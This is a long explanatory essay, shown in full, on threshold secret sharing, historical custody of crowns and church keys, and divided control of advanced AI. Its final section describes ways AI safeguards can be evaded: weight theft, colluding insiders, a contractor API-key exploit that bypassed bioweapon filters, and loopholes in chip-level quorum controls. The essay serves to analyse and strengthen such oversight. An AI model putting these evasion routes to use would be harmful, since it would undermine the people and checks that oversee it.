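In the earlier example, the secret was 5, the shares lay on the curve f(x) = 5 + 3x + 2x², and the arithmetic was modulo 17. To refresh the shares, the holders add a second curve that is zero at x = 0, such as g(x) = 4x + x².

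| Holder (x) | Old share | g(x) modulo 17 | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 3 | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 13 |
| 5 | 2 | 11 | 13 |

The secret is the curve's height at x = 0, where g adds nothing, so it stays the same. Holders 1, 2 and 3 can recover it with the same weights as before:

3·15 − 3·14 + 1·2 = 5

Now suppose a thief copied holder 1's share before the refresh and those of holders 2 and 3 after it. The thief has three shares, but they give the wrong answer:

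3·10 − 3·14 + 1·2 = −10 ≡ 7

Someone who knew g could fix this by adding 5 to the old share, so no single person should choose g. Instead, each holder picks a random curve that is zero at x = 0 and sends every other holder one point on it. The sum of these curves is g, and each holder learns only their own point on g. A dishonest holder could try to change the secret by using a curve that is not zero at x = 0, but the verifiable sharing described earlier would expose this. Holders can also detect a damaged share and rebuild it for its owner, so that losses don't accumulate.

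A yearly refresh cuts the thief's chance of success over 20 years from 94% to 7% with a threshold of three, and from 51% to about 0.01% with a threshold of five.

These gains depend on the thief getting fewer than k shares in any one period. A theft under way during a refresh counts toward the periods before and after it. In the example, two corrupt holders could work out the whole curve g from their two points and the fact that it is zero at x = 0. They could then update any old share they had stolen. Frequent refreshes also do little against a common-cause failure. Chainflip changed its whole key every three days, but one software flaw exposed enough shares at once.

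The holders must also destroy their old shares, because three of them will always be enough to reconstruct the key. A share may survive in a forgotten backup or a photograph of a paper copy, and no holder can prove that every copy is gone.

### Handing the secret to a new committee

A refresh changes the shares but keeps the same keyholders. *CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a way for one committee to pass a secret to another, even if the two have no members in common. The method was designed for blockchains, where computers join and leave and a committee might last a day, but it would also work for people who serve for years.

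A handover is dangerous because both committees are active. If the threshold is three, each committee is supposed to be safe with two corrupt members. But an attacker might control two members of each committee, for a total of four, which exceeds the threshold. CHURP therefore raises the threshold from k to 2k − 1 during the handover, in this case from three to five, and lowers it again afterward.

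To make this possible, members hold rows of a grid of numbers instead of points on a curve. Here is a made-up grid for a committee in which any two of three members, A, B and C, can recover the secret. The arithmetic is again modulo 17. The secret, 5, is the entry in row 0 and column 0, which is outside the part shown.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (row 1) | 4 | 14 | 4 |
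| B (row 2) | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| C (row 3) | 13 | 16 | 6 |

Each column's numbers lie on a straight line, so any two rows determine the rest of the grid. Each row's numbers lie on a parabola, so someone who has only columns needs three. Suppose C leaves and D joins.

1. **The threshold goes up.** A, B and D each take charge of a column. A and B send D their entries in column 3, which are 4 and 5. D can follow the line back to row 0 and get 3. In the same way, A gets 8 for column 1 and B gets 13 for column 2. It would now take all three of them to recover the secret: 3·8 − 3·13 + 1·3 = −12 ≡ 5.
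2. **The numbers change.** The new members jointly create a random grid that is zero where row 0 meets column 0, and add it to the old one. C's row no longer fits.
3. **The threshold comes down.** The members exchange entries until each has a full row of the new grid, and any two can again recover the secret.

Nobody calculates the secret during the handover, and the old committee can keep using it until the handover ends. If some members cheat, the others can be sure of finishing only if at least 2k − 1 members of the old committee take part, where k is the number needed for ordinary use. A three-of-seven committee should therefore hold its handover while it still has at least five members.

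The new committee can have a different size and threshold, which the members must agree on outside the protocol. A higher threshold applies only to the new shares, so if a three-of-seven committee hands over to a five-of-nine committee, any three of the original seven who kept their old shares can still recover the secret.

### Keyholders who leave, and those who take their place

The danger from former keyholders therefore grows with every handover. Suppose each member of a three-of-seven committee has a 5% chance of keeping a share and being willing to misuse it. A single committee has a 0.38% chance of including at least three such people, but the chance that at least one of fifty former committees does is 17%.

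Replacing one or two keyholders at a time, and refreshing the shares after each departure, helps against people who decide to keep a share as they leave. It helps little against people who have kept every share since they joined, because those who served together will have shares from the same refresh, which can be combined. A better defense is to store each share in a device that can use it without revealing it. For example, the smart cards for the internet's root key stay at the site, so a departing officer who hands over the box key has nothing left to misuse.

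The surest remedy is to change the secret. A new signing key makes all the old shares useless once everyone has stopped accepting the old key. This change can take years of preparation, as ICANN found with the root key.

None of this settles who should join the committee. Maram and colleagues do not address that question, and they assume that everyone already knows which digital identity belongs to each member. If k corrupt members control the list of newcomers, they can give every seat to their friends, and the handover will still run correctly. Even an honest committee could admit an impostor whose credentials looked valid.

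### What still depends on hard problems

Shamir's scheme itself does not rely on any mathematical problem being hard to solve. But keyholders who work at a distance need encryption to keep their messages private and signatures to prove who sent them, and both usually rely on such problems. CHURP's checks on its members do too. CHURP's fastest version also needs someone to destroy a secret number when the system is set up. If that goes wrong, the members can detect the failure and switch to a slower version, which is safe only if fewer than a third of them are corrupt.

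Refreshing can create a new weakness if the original dealer delivered the shares by hand but the holders refresh them over the internet. An eavesdropper who recorded the refresh messages and broke their encryption 30 years later could work out g for each refresh, then combine shares stolen in different decades as if no refresh had taken place. Recording a single handover could be worse, because the eavesdropper could calculate the secret from the decrypted messages without stealing any shares.

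### The discoveries of late 2026

Thirty years may be optimistic. On November 30, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography by an internal version of its Claude model. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one described a new attack and the other three supported the security of lattice systems. The attack targets structured lattices, whose regular patterns make them efficient. ML-DSA uses them, and so does ML-KEM, the matching American standard for agreeing on encryption keys.

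The attack does not break either standard. It needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has, and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of outside cryptographers, found that it takes far more work than older attacks that were already hopeless. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations would not be nearly enough for the smallest versions of the standards. (The observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms.)

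The attack matters because it shows that making the lattice's components larger raises the difficulty of a quantum attack much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. ML-KEM and ML-DSA instead become stronger by using more components of a fixed size, so the result does not carry over to them directly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson went further in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), writing that the two underlying problems can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, though he agreed that the attack is impractical. His view is compatible with the panel's, but the panel's is more useful to someone choosing a system today. CIRG expects the attack to improve but does not know whether it will ever threaten real systems.

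Two days later, the NSA and two other American agencies issued a more urgent warning that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant methods. On December 3 the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that this discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice papers (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The same day, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its quantum-resistant standards.

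Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said on December 5 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies are not publishing their methods and did not name the algorithms.

The NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, but still accepted RSA, an older method, as a stopgap. Filippo Valsorda (2026), who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, guessed from this in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure much of the internet, are broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance had already named the same large curve and size of RSA key. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, adds that Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert,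 heard from a source he trusts that one of these curves was broken.

| Method | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Shamir's secret sharing | Unaffected |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Not broken; the new quantum attack costs more than older attacks |
| Unstructured lattices | Not broken, and on firmer theoretical ground than before |
| Some cryptography now in use | Real weaknesses, but the details are secret |
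| 256-bit elliptic curves | Suspected to be among the weakened methods, but unconfirmed |

Valsorda is probably right, though a rumor and the wording of an advisory are weak evidence. An organization can act without knowing whether he is right, because the threat from quantum computers was already a reason to replace these curves. FROST usually runs on curves of this size, so its users should now replace it sooner.

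### Changing algorithms before the old ones fail

In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), Bellovin recalls how often the official advice has changed. The NSA urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves in 2005. Ten years later it told those who hadn't yet moved to save their money and wait for quantum-resistant methods, which NIST standardized in 2024. An arrangement that lasted 300 years and changed its algorithms every 20 would need 15 changes. If each had a 2% chance of going badly wrong, the chance of at least one disaster would be 26%.

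Keyholders normally vouch for a new signing key by signing it with the old one, as ICANN does. This works only while the old signature method is secure. Once it is broken, a forger can sign a rival key, and outsiders cannot tell from the signatures which new key is real. The keyholders would then have to prove their identity another way, such as by meeting the outsiders in person. They would be wise to create a reserve key beforehand, based on different mathematics, and to give its fingerprint on paper to everyone who might need it.

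Outsiders also have to stop accepting the old key. As Valsorda points out, a system that checks signatures is unsafe as long as it trusts even one key of a vulnerable type. For example, a single old device in a remote bunker could still act on a forged order.

Knowing when to move to new cryptography is hard. Anthropic and OpenAI told the American government about the problem privately and plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027. Most other organizations heard of it only in December, and someone hostile who discovered it might have told nobody. But Soghoian warns that a rushed change could take important systems offline.

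The replacement algorithm may also turn out to be weak. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed quantum-resistant signature scheme, though it affected no production system. CIRG therefore recommends combining methods that rest on different mathematics and designing systems so that operators can replace any one method quickly.

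A new encryption algorithm cannot protect messages that somebody has already recorded. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later, and Bellovin notes that the agency has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more. If a recording might expose the shares of a signing key, the keyholders can still create a new key and retire the old one. They have no such remedy for a weapon design, which stays secret only if nobody recorded the messages or the old encryption holds.

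### Doing without hard problems

Keyholders can avoid this danger by using only methods that are safe against unlimited computing power. They can encrypt messages with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message, which they deliver in advance and never reuse. They can use similar one-time keys to prove who sent a message.

A small committee needs very little pad. When seven keyholders refresh the shares of a 256-bit secret, each sends a 32-byte number to each of the other six, using 1,344 bytes of pad in total. A century of yearly refreshes would take about 134 kilobytes, plus some more for checking who sent what. It is harder to exchange the pads, because people have to meet or send couriers, and they must then guard the pads as carefully as the shares. Catching cheats also becomes harder. The simplest protocols that catch them with certainty, without relying on problems assumed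 to be hard to compute, need more than two-thirds of the members to be honest, so a committee of seven could tolerate only two cheats.

These methods cannot replace public signatures, because every signing key has a public half that an attacker can work from. They can therefore protect a warhead's code, but not a signing key such as the internet's root key.

Protecting a large secret this way takes a lot of storage and data transfer. An organization would normally encrypt an archive and split only the short key, but someone could copy the encrypted archive and break the encryption later. The organization could split the archive itself, but each share would be as large as the original. For a one-terabyte archive, seven keyholders would have to store seven terabytes in total and exchange 42 terabytes at every refresh, either delivering the data by hand or encrypting it with one-time pads of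 the same size.

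## Custody arrangements that have lasted for centuries

A small yearly risk becomes large over centuries. If an arrangement has a 1% chance of failing each year, the chance that it fails at least once in 300 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. With a yearly risk of 0.1%, the chance is still 26%. An arrangement needs a yearly risk of about 0.035%, or 1 in 2,850, to have a 90% chance of lasting 300 years without a failure.

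### How little a clean record proves

Nobody can measure a risk as small as 1 in 2,850 by watching one arrangement for a lifetime. If it has gone N years without failing, 95% confidence rules out only yearly risks above about 3/N. A higher risk would have left less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996.)

American nuclear forces have gone about 80 years without a known unauthorized detonation. That record rules out only yearly risks above roughly 4%, and a force with a 4% yearly risk would almost certainly have such a detonation within 300 years. Ruling out yearly risks above 0.035% would take about 8,500 years without one.

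The nine nuclear-armed states have had nuclear weapons for roughly 500 years between them. Pooling their records lowers the upper limit on the yearly risk of failure to 3/500, or 0.6%, but at that rate any one state would still have an 84% chance of failing within 300 years.

The pooled figure is also too optimistic. It treats each country's years as independent tests, but American and Soviet forces went through the same crises, and whatever calmed a crisis lowered the risk for both. Countries have also borrowed safeguards from one another, so a weakness in one may exist in several. Some governments may also have hidden their failures, and an unauthorized launch that started a large nuclear war might have left no survivors to record it.

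Risk also varies from year to year. Suppose an arrangement is perfectly safe in ordinary years but faces an upheaval every 50 years, with a 30% chance of failing each time. The average risk is 0.6% a year. An observer would learn nothing about the danger from forty quiet years, yet the chance of at least one failure over 300 years would be 88%. Old customs of guarding crowns and churches are useful evidence because some of them have been through several wars and revolutions.

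### Seven keys in Prague

A door with seven locks protects the Bohemian crown jewels in St. Vitus Cathedral at Prague Castle. The keyholders are the Czech president, the prime minister, the speakers of both houses of parliament, the archbishop of Prague, the dean of the cathedral chapter and the mayor of Prague. All seven must be present to open the door.

Prague Castle's *The Bohemian Crown Jewels* dates the medieval crown's seven keys to 1791, when Leopold II agreed to return the jewels from Vienna, as the Bohemian Estates (the kingdom's assembly) had asked. Five locks secured an iron grille and two more secured a chest, whose keys went to two guards. The jewels later moved to another room, but the number of keys stayed the same. The offices that hold the keys have changed, and now include the president, an office that did not exist in 1791.

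The locks have not always kept the jewels in place. According to the personal blog Once I Was a Clever Boy (2011), the jewels went to Vienna during Austria's war with Prussia and came back in 1867. In 1938 they were secretly moved to a bank safe in Žilina, Slovakia, and for part of 1945 they were kept behind a wall. Moving them was probably sensible, since locks offer little protection against an approaching army.

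The arrangement failed during the German occupation. On November 19, 1941, Reinhard Heydrich, the Nazi official in charge of the country, made President Emil Hácha hand over all seven keys, according to Our Beautiful Prague, a popular history blog. Heydrich had to coerce only one keyholder, because Hácha could get him the other six keys. Hácha was unlikely to risk lives for a crown, since he had signed away his country's independence in 1939 after Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague.

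According to a legend repeated by VisitCzechia (2025), Heydrich put the crown on his head and died because of a curse on anyone who wears it without the right to. Czechoslovak paratroopers sent from Britain killed him in 1942.

The locks were still there under communist rule. Cibulka (1969), in *Korunovační klenoty království českého*, described an inconspicuous steel door with seven locks in a corner of the St. Wenceslas Chapel. It is harder to establish who held the keys at the time, but this may not have mattered much. The ruling party controlled the president, the prime minister and the mayor, so it had little reason to break in.

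Today's keyholders have little to gain from cheating, because the crown is too famous to sell and the last coronation was in 1836. Solic notes in *The gate open to the Bohemian crown jewels* that after 1918 the jewels no longer served their original purpose but remained symbols of the state. For most of their history, the seven keys have therefore guarded an object that gives nobody any legal power.

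The keyholders also act in public. The president alone decides when to display the jewels, usually about every five years, but all seven keyholders have to come to the cathedral. Radio Prague's *Bohemian crown jewels returned to vault after short exhibition* reports that almost 34,000 people saw an eight-day exhibition for the country's thirtieth anniversary, and that the keyholders then met again to lock the vault. These meetings would quickly reveal a lost key.

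### The Hungarian crown and its guards

The Holy Crown of Hungary was much more useful to whoever had it. By the late fifteenth century, Hungarians generally believed that only a king crowned with it had full royal power, including the right to appoint bishops and approve laws.

In 1440 Queen Elizabeth, who was pregnant and recently widowed, wanted the crown for the son she expected. A powerful group of nobles wanted her to marry the king of Poland instead. Elizabeth sent Helene Kottanner, a lady of her court, to steal the crown from the castle of Visegrád. Kottanner described how she did it in *A Brave Woman Steals the Royal Crown*.

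Kottanner already had the queen's signet, which was used to seal the locks, and the keys to the outer door. The castellan, who ran the castle, had thought of sleeping beside the door but fell ill, so he wrapped one of its locks in a cloth and sealed the cloth. While Kottanner kept watch, a Hungarian nobleman and his servant filed off the inner locks and burned open the crown's case. They fitted new locks, stamped them with the queen's signet and put the castellan's cloth back. In the morning they carried the crown out inside a pillow.

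The seals could not reveal the theft because the thieves had the genuine signet. That spring, when the queen announced that she had the crown, one leading nobleman still hoped it was at Visegrád. Kottanner credits God with much of her success and may have exaggerated her own part, but the theft is not in doubt.

The archbishop crowned the queen's son when he was twelve weeks old. Her opponents planned to crown the Polish king with a substitute taken from a reliquary of St. Stephen, and the Estates declared the substitute equally valid until they recovered the original. This was much like revoking a stolen key and issuing a new one, but it did not work for long because the public still believed in the old crown. Matthias Corvinus, who became king in 1458, reigned for more than five years without a coronation and paid a heavy ransom to get the crown back from Emperor Frederick III.

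In 1464 a new law made the crown's safety a joint duty of the king, the great lords and the nobility. Radvánszky (1972), in *Das Amt des Kronhüters in Staatsrecht und Geschichte Ungarns*, traces what followed. (He was a nephew of one of the last two guards, and some of his evidence for 1944 comes from his uncle.) A law of 1500 called for two lay guards, whom the king and the Estates would choose together. The guards lost control of the crown at least four times:

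| Period | Who took the crown | What the guards did |
|---|---|---|
| 1526–1606 | Rival kings, briefly the Ottoman sultan, and then the Habsburgs, who moved it to Vienna and Prague | The office almost disappeared |
| 1783 | Joseph II, who wanted it in Vienna | He ordered them to move it |
| 1848 | A revolutionary committee of doubtful legality | One guard handed it over, possibly under pressure |
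| 1944 | Hungary's fascist government | They objected, but the government stopped them from following it |

Four failures in 480 years is about 0.8% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in 300 years would be 92%. The count could be higher, since Gabriel Bethlen, the prince of Transylvania, also had the crown for a time in the early seventeenth century.

The safeguards were good on paper. Under a peace treaty of 1606, one of the two guards was supposed to be Protestant, so that they would have different loyalties. The king came to nominate four candidates for each post, and parliament chose one. Guards swore an oath and could not hold certain other high offices. When a guard died, parliament released his heirs from responsibility only after they had handed everything over. Péter Révay, one of the first guards under the new system, took his oath seriously and stayed with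 the crown through a war.

But the balance between the guards did not last. Parliament elected no Protestant guards in the eighteenth century until 1790, and Protestants tolerated this. In the 1930s the prime minister worked privately to get a guard chosen who opposed the Habsburgs' return. The crown still formally had two independent guards, but the government had helped to choose one for his politics.

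The locks had a similar weakness. In the late nineteenth century the government built a strongroom in Buda Castle that needed three keys, one for the prime minister and one for each of the two guards. Every key had a duplicate, and in June 1918 one of the guards, Count Gyula Ambrózy, discovered that the prime minister's head of personnel had all three duplicates. That official could have opened the strongroom alone, although the rule required three people. Ambrózy took one set away. When communists seized power the next year, he feared that a copy of his colleague's key was still in the office.

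Hungary's 1928 law on the crown specified in detail who would keep each key, but it also let the prime minister take urgent measures without the guards. The soldiers who protected the crown already answered to his government. In October 1944, as the Red Army approached, the prime minister and the guards moved the crown in its iron chest from the strongroom to a bombproof cellar. Five days later the fascist leader Ferenc Szálasi took power with German help. The move had made it easier for him to get the crown, because the prime minister's office had the original key to the chest.

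Szálasi insisted on taking his oath before the crown. One guard, unwilling to leave the crown, brought it to him, and the other pretended to be ill. In December the government moved the crown close to the Austrian border without the guards' consent, citing the emergency provisions of the 1928 law. The crown then went abroad, but the guards learned this only the next spring.

Hungary rebuilt the office after each of the earlier failures and later got the crown back. According to Arroque's *Guardians of the Holy Crown*, the army has had a Crown Guard again since 2011. Radvánszky credits these revivals to a lasting belief in the crown's sacred power. The crown and that belief have lasted much better than the office or its rules.

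### Two families at the Holy Sepulchre

The Church of the Holy Sepulchre in Jerusalem, which stands where many Christians believe Jesus was buried, has Muslim doorkeepers. The Joudeh family holds the key, and the Nuseibeh family opens and closes the door.

World Literature Today's *The Keys to the Church of the Holy Sepulchre* says that Saladin, the Muslim ruler who took Jerusalem from the Crusaders in October 1187, gave both families their duties. The date it gives, February 10, 1187, cannot be right, because he had not yet captured the city. According to Jerusalem Story, the Nuseibehs trace their duty to the first Muslim conquest, in the seventh century, with a break under the Crusaders.

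Adeeb Joudeh, the current keyholder, told Daily Sabah (2017) that the documents go back only to the sixteenth century, and he showed the newspaper dozens of Ottoman decrees. Some researchers, however, think Saladin probably appointed the families, to assert Muslim dominance and collect a tax from visitors. The written evidence covers at most about 500 years, which is still roughly twice the age of Prague's seven keys.

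The families have kept their roles through Ottoman, British, Jordanian and Israeli rule. According to CNEWA, a Catholic aid agency, Wajeeh Nuseibeh's father replaced a cousin in 1967, and Wajeeh took over when his father died in 1986. Inheritance avoids a fight over each appointment, but it makes an unsuitable keyholder hard to remove. Al-Monitor (2018) reported that Joudeh was resisting community and political pressure to give up the key.

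The division between the families is a custom that no second lock enforces. The families have relaxed it by employing another man to open the door early on most mornings, according to CNEWA. This would be a serious lapse at a missile base, but it does little harm at a church that is supposed to open every day.

The Christian churches that share the building probably do more to keep the doorkeepers honest. Wajeeh Nuseibeh said he took orders from the Greek Orthodox, the Armenians and the Catholics, not from the government. An Ottoman decree of 1767 divided the church between Western and Eastern Christians, and another ruling confirmed the division in 1852. According to Christianity Today (2008), nobody has been happy with the division since or agreed on how to change it. The rival clergy see the door every day and would presumably notice if the doorkeepers favored one church. None of them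 would want a rival to have the key, which is a good reason to leave it with outsiders.

Governments have also had little need to take the key, because a state with soldiers in Jerusalem can close the street to the church no matter who has the right to unlock the door.

### The arrangements that disappeared

People study these three cases because some part of each survives. This is survivorship bias, and it makes old arrangements look safer than they were. Suppose rulers had set up 1,000 such arrangements 300 years ago, each with a 1% chance of failing every year. About 49 would have survived. Each of those would still have a 1% chance of failing the next year, however skilled its founders might seem to visitors.

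The 3/N rule therefore doesn't work for an arrangement chosen because it had lasted. A fair estimate would require listing every comparable arrangement from, say, 1700 and finding out what happened to each. Many would have left few records. Poland had several royal crowns, for example, but a sword is the only original piece of regalia that survives from its first dynasty.

An object's survival can also hide failures of custody. The crowns in Prague and Budapest are intact even though Heydrich obtained all seven keys and Szálasi's government took the Hungarian crown from its guards. An owner can ransom a stolen crown or dig up a buried one, but cannot undo the use of a nuclear weapon.

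### Prestige and power

People had very different incentives to break the three arrangements. The key to the Holy Sepulchre brings its holder honor, and the Bohemian crown has crowned nobody since 1836. The Hungarian crown could make a claimant's rule legitimate, and people stole it, ransomed it and took it across borders. In 1945, after Szálasi's government had fled, its foreign minister wrote to the US State Department claiming that the government was still sovereign because it had the crown.

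Three cases cannot prove that usefulness caused the difference, since Hungary also had unusually many wars. But one would expect usefulness to have this effect. Even the Hungarian crown worked only as long as other people believed in it, whereas a weapon works whether or not anyone accepts its owner's right to use it. Power of that kind would draw stronger attempts to take it than any crown, from people who could offer larger bribes and make worse threats. If this raised the yearly risk of failure from 0.035% to 0.35%, the chance that custody lasts 300 years would fall from 90% to 35%.

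## Applying divided control to advanced AI and to a superintelligence

A developer makes an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model behaves as intended, and then runs the model on specialized chips. People could therefore put four things under a k-of-n rule.

| Lock on | What it would prevent | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the weights | One employee or thief copying the model and running it elsewhere | Misuse by people who may use the model where it is |
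| Changes to training or standing instructions | One person giving the model a hidden loyalty or removing its limits | Misuse of the model as it stands |
| High-stakes orders | One person telling the model to do something drastic | Action by a model that does not wait for orders |
| Computing hardware | Large-scale training or use without permission | Harmful work that looks ordinary, and work on chips without locks |

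Weights are a computer file, so a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place, as A.Q. Khan did with centrifuge drawings, and the owner cannot revoke the copy. The stolen model may also be more dangerous than the product on sale. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's safety report of that name, Anthropic's Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which is offered only by invitation. Fable 5 simply runs with more filters that block dangerous requests, and a thief could leave them out.

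Someone who alters a model during training does not need to steal anything, because the developer will deliver the altered model to its customers. A lock on training therefore protects everyone who later relies on the model. A lock on orders most closely resembles launch keys. Of the four locks, only the one on hardware could restrain a developer who ignored the others.

### What Anthropic does now

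In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard, called ASL-3, for its most capable model. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* lists two-party authorization for access to model weights among more than 100 controls, along with tighter procedures for changing the company's systems. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If a model's weights filled one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte a second, copying them out would take almost 12 days, which would give somebody time to notice.

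Anthropic designed these measures against attackers who do not work for a government. The critical post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* points out that the policy then in force covered ordinary employees but put "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" out of scope. Two-party authorization should stop one dishonest engineer, but Anthropic did not promise that it would stop two engineers recruited by an intelligence service. The record of collusion in banks and armored-car companies suggests that such collusion is worth planning for. The company's newer Frontier Safety Roadmap is more ambitious, and its goals include preventing sabotage of its models and dangerous use within Anthropic itself.

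A 2026 incident shows why protecting the weights is not enough. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a password that lets software use a model. They used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. They did not need the weights to do this, and nobody took any. The flaw stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

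Anthropic also reviews records of how its own staff use its models. As of August 2026, this monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computers.

Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic removed some text from its published *Pilot Risk Report* (2025) but showed everything to METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, and asked whether the cuts were appropriate. METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) relied partly on nonpublic evidence from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the security of model weights and an appendix that the company redacted completely. Outside review is better than asking the public to trust Anthropic, but METR still depends on the company for much of what it sees. Anyone can watch ICANN's officers open their boxes, but two Anthropic employees approve access to a model in private,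 so outsiders can't tell whether the second one read the request.

Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, who work on hardware for verifying AI, write in IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* that no developer can currently prove how it trained a model or what safeguards it uses without giving someone full access to the model.

The second person must also be able to recognize a mistake, and that is getting harder. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model. The company's most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models' abilities. An official who must approve the use of such a model is in much the same position as a guard who does not understand warheads.

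### Who controls the developer

Whoever runs a company can usually rewrite its security rules, so it matters whether one person can run it. Fortune described how Anthropic is controlled in October 2026, after the company filed to go public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock. A single share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. The seven co-founders hold that share through a company of their own, and their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days.

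At least three of the seven founders must remain for the group to keep its power, a separate requirement from the number needed to use it. This prevents one or two remaining founders from inheriting the influence of all seven. The rule also avoids lock-out, because if five founders leave and the group's control lapses, the other shareholders can still vote.

The trust and the founders each decide different matters without needing the other's consent, so they do not work like two keys to one lock. They check each other only to the extent that the directors the trust elects are willing to oppose the founders. Public shareholders have almost no say. The trust's power has no end date, but an amendment can change it, so its strength depends on who must approve amendments.

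Anthropic changed its safety policy in April 2026 to let the trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers, which gives the trust some ability to get information. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an outside reading of the policy, reports that it also gives the chief executive, another senior executive, the board and the trust a chance to veto big advances in capability. The reading describes these commitments as soft and finds little in Anthropic's plans that is likely to bind the company.

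Collective ownership is useful for decisions that take weeks, such as whether to train a more powerful model, but it does little to stop an order that an executive can give in minutes. The board can dismiss the executive afterwards, unless the order has already taken away its power to do so.

### A quorum in the chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the lock in the hardware. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler processor that could inspect everything entering and leaving the chip. If someone tried to break in, the device would erase its secret keys, and it could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. A modern PAL similarly disables a warhead when someone tampers with it.

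The second processor could, for example, block the training of models above a certain size, or encrypt a model's weights so that they ran only on approved devices. A stolen copy would then be as useless as a warhead without its code. The chip's owner, a government or a quorum of states could set the rules, and a large training run could require the approval of several states.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain how a quorum would change the rules:

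1. The approvers examine the new software and sign a digital fingerprint of it, each with a separate private key.
2. The chip checks the signatures against its list of approvers. It ignores strangers and counts nobody twice.
3. If at least k approvers have signed, the chip accepts the update.
4. The new software may contain a different list of approvers or a different value of k.

The last step lets the arrangement outlive the states that founded it, but it is the most dangerous step. Under a five-of-seven rule, five states could use one update to expel the other two and lower the threshold to one. Petrie and Aarne would allow different thresholds for different kinds of update, and changes to the list of approvers surely need the highest. Requiring all seven would prevent expulsions, but if one key were lost, the list could never be changed again.

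Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, prefer to require a small group of major powers to approve every new rule unanimously. They expect that no major power would accept a system in which the others could outvote it, for example to slow down the type of chip it uses most. Under unanimity, however, the rules can be no stricter than the most reckless approver will accept.

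Each version of the rules would expire after a set time, perhaps three months, and the chips would then stop working until they received a new one. This is meant to ensure that everyone adopts new rules. If the approvers could not agree on a new version, every chip covered by the agreement would shut down, so Aarne and Petrie would let some fraction of the approvers extend the old version. A state could then cheat by publicly signing a stricter version while secretly extending the old one for its own data centers. Requiring a majority for extensions makes this harder, but with only three approvers, any two could threaten to let the third's chips stop working. Another remedy, which nobody has yet worked out in detail, is to keep each approver's key in a device that numbers its signatures and will not sign two conflicting versions.

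Chips could fall back on a basic set of permissions after expiry, such as running small computations and models already known to be safe, so that expiry wouldn't threaten ordinary users. But if someone found a security flaw in those permanent permissions, nobody could force users to fix it.

The four researchers are frank about other limits:

- **Intent:** A chip cannot tell whether someone is looking for flaws in software in order to repair them or to exploit them.
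- **Coverage:** The rules would not reach old chips or small collections of ordinary ones, and a state that makes its own chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing them without locks.
- **Future rules:** The original idea was to forbid certain abuses forever, such as secret surveillance. This is probably not feasible yet, because engineers would have to define each abuse exactly and write software that never needed correcting.
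- **Time:** Petrie and Aarne estimate that locks built into new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older hardware from the most advanced AI work, once a manufacturer started on them.

If a manufacturer had started in April 2025, when the estimate was published, the change would finish between about the beginning of 2029 and early 2033. Adding locks to existing chips would be faster but less secure. In *Guaranteeable Memory*, Petrie has since suggested another design, in which a small open-source chip sits beneath the AI chip's memory and observes the data passing through. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a review based on a specialist workshop, also treats attacks on such devices as an open research question.

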